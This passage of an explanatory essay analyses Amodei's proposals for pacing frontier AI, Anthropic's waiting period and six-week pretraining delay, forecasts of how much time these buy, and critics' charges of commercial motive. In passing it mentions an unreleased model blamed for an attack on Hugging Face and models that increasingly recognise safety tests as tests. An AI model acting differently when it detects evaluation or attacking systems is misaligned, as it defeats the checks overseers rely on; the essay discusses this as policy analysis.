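The first three are risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would then test it. All frontier companies would have to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had begun to do. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal as letting the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release. This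 goes beyond the June proposal, which concentrated on release, and covers the kind of unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei pointed out that AI companies have used models for years to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently or to write code that filters data. He contrasted these uses with a fully closed self-improvement loop, which he thought would be dangerous for any company to run. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

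The waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models. If each model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can work on its successor, there can be at most four to six generations a year, however capable the models are. That would matter little while people still do much of the work and new models take months anyway, but a great deal if AI could otherwise build a better version of itself every week. The waiting period does not separate acceptable from dangerous uses, because once it ends a company could hand over as much of its research to the model as before.

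Amodei and Lifland differ most on method over the fifth principle, pacing the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is easier to measure because inspectors can count chips, whereas judging whether safety has kept up depends on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. But a cap restricts careful and careless companies equally, so it gives neither a reason to improve their safeguards.

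Amodei wanted the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed letting companies use compliance with it as a defence against lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also accepted Amodei's answer to the worry about China, which was that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

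It is uncertain whether such a law will pass. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails, Reuters reported, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

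### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic has adopted some of this without waiting for Congress. As an experiment, after training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step, and would have the law require a wait four to six times as long.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. The main aims were to protect the model's weights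 from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz reported that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked how anyone could tell whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of their training. The suspicion is reasonable, because the company had released new models in November. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Anthropic's new embedded evaluators could check more directly, by comparing the delay with the company's schedule from before it decided on the new standard.

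A third, RogerDearnaley, thought the focus on six weeks missed the more demanding measures in Amodei's essay, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the delay, because a company gains little if it waits six weeks and then carries on as before, while a larger safety team keeps helping afterwards.

### How much time do these measures buy?

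Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tried to estimate this with the group's model of AI progress. The estimates cover two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research, which would fully automate that work, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
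| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement, however small. The figures for the shorter wait are based on the assumption that it stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland stresses the high uncertainty and thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

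A rough calculation shows why waiting 14 days does not simply cost 14 days. During the wait, researchers still have the previous model. If it lets them work at speed *v*₁ and the new one at speed *v*₂, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

*w*(1 − *v*₁/*v*₂) days.

If every new model makes research 50% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by just under five days per model, and a 60- to 90-day wait delays it by 20 to 30. These delays add up, so a 14-day wait for each of six successive models would delay research by about four weeks in total. If new models speed up research by less than 50%, the delay is shorter. The wait therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up the most, which is useful in a speed limit.

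The surprisingly small effect of the six-week delay probably has a similar explanation. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so the model it starts pretraining in January should benefit from whatever its researchers learned in the meantime. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the effect over a year would have been modest. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Losing six weeks out of 52 would reduce that to about 1.8 times (2 × 46/52).

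Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was right that it matters commercially, since six weeks would use up half of Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead of its nearest rival. But a company can lose much of its lead without giving the world much more time. If a competitor is only a month behind and does not wait, the same capabilities arrive at most a month later, and the delay mainly changes which company builds them first. The argument for putting the waiting period into law is that every company would then have to wait, so each would lose less of its lead and the public would gain more time.

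### Is Anthropic's best good enough?

Lifland supports most of Amodei's measures but thinks they fall far short. In Lifland's view, making the danger very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown within the United States would not be enough. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

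Amodei gives three reasons for not pausing. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. (If Anthropic ever stopped believing that last point, he writes, it would stop.) Lifland's plan partly addresses the worry about authoritarian states, because the United States would resume before it lost its lead. The plan would postpone the benefits, but the delay is easier to justify if alignment is very hard. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how hard it is, and no experiment has yet settled the question. Amodei's promise to stop is also hard to rely on, because he gives no test that outsiders could use to judge when the company ought to have changed its mind. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February was meant to provide one.

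Mowshowitz criticizes the strategy behind the essay. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition makes other companies copy them. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but sees a flaw. Candidates want Anthropic to hire them, so they may exaggerate how much they care about its practices, and rivals may then get a false impression of what attracts talent.

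Mowshowitz thinks the larger problem is that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". He argues that the company tries to stay near the front to influence others, which encourages them to build superintelligence faster too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being the leader gives Anthropic more influence but "also accelerates the field".

RogerDearnaley's defence of the strategy shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that things go well with 80% probability if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and 60% if another company does. If Anthropic's chance of being first is *q*, competing gives an overall probability of

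0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.2*q*.

Dropping out gives 0.6, so on these invented figures Anthropic should compete even if it has little chance of winning. But the calculation assumes that its presence does not make the race more dangerous. If its presence lowers the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points whoever wins, competing is better only when *q* is above one in four. With several strong competitors, it is far from certain that *q* is that high, and a company's founders are likely to overestimate it.

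### The charge of commercial motive

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that criticised the company more harshly. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. This range made the statement newsworthy, but it also means the signatories do not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

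The accusation of racing is hard to deny, as Anthropic says much the same in business language in its prospectus. The timing of the warnings has also led people to ask whether they are a way to make money. Anthropic filed a draft for its share listing in early June and released Claude Fable 5 in the same week that The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* discussed the essay calling for binding rules. The second essay on pacing came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

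A slowdown that applies to everyone can benefit a leading company by making it easier to keep its lead, but it might appeal less to a new entrant hoping to catch up. In September, Amodei presented keeping that lead as an advantage of coordinated pacing, writing that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

But some of what he asked for in November would be bad for a company that only wanted to protect its position. Such a company would normally prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, and would want compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei argued against both. His company was also the only one to delay for six weeks, so its rivals could use the time to catch up. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's conduct in detail, thinks that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and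 that in other cases circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.
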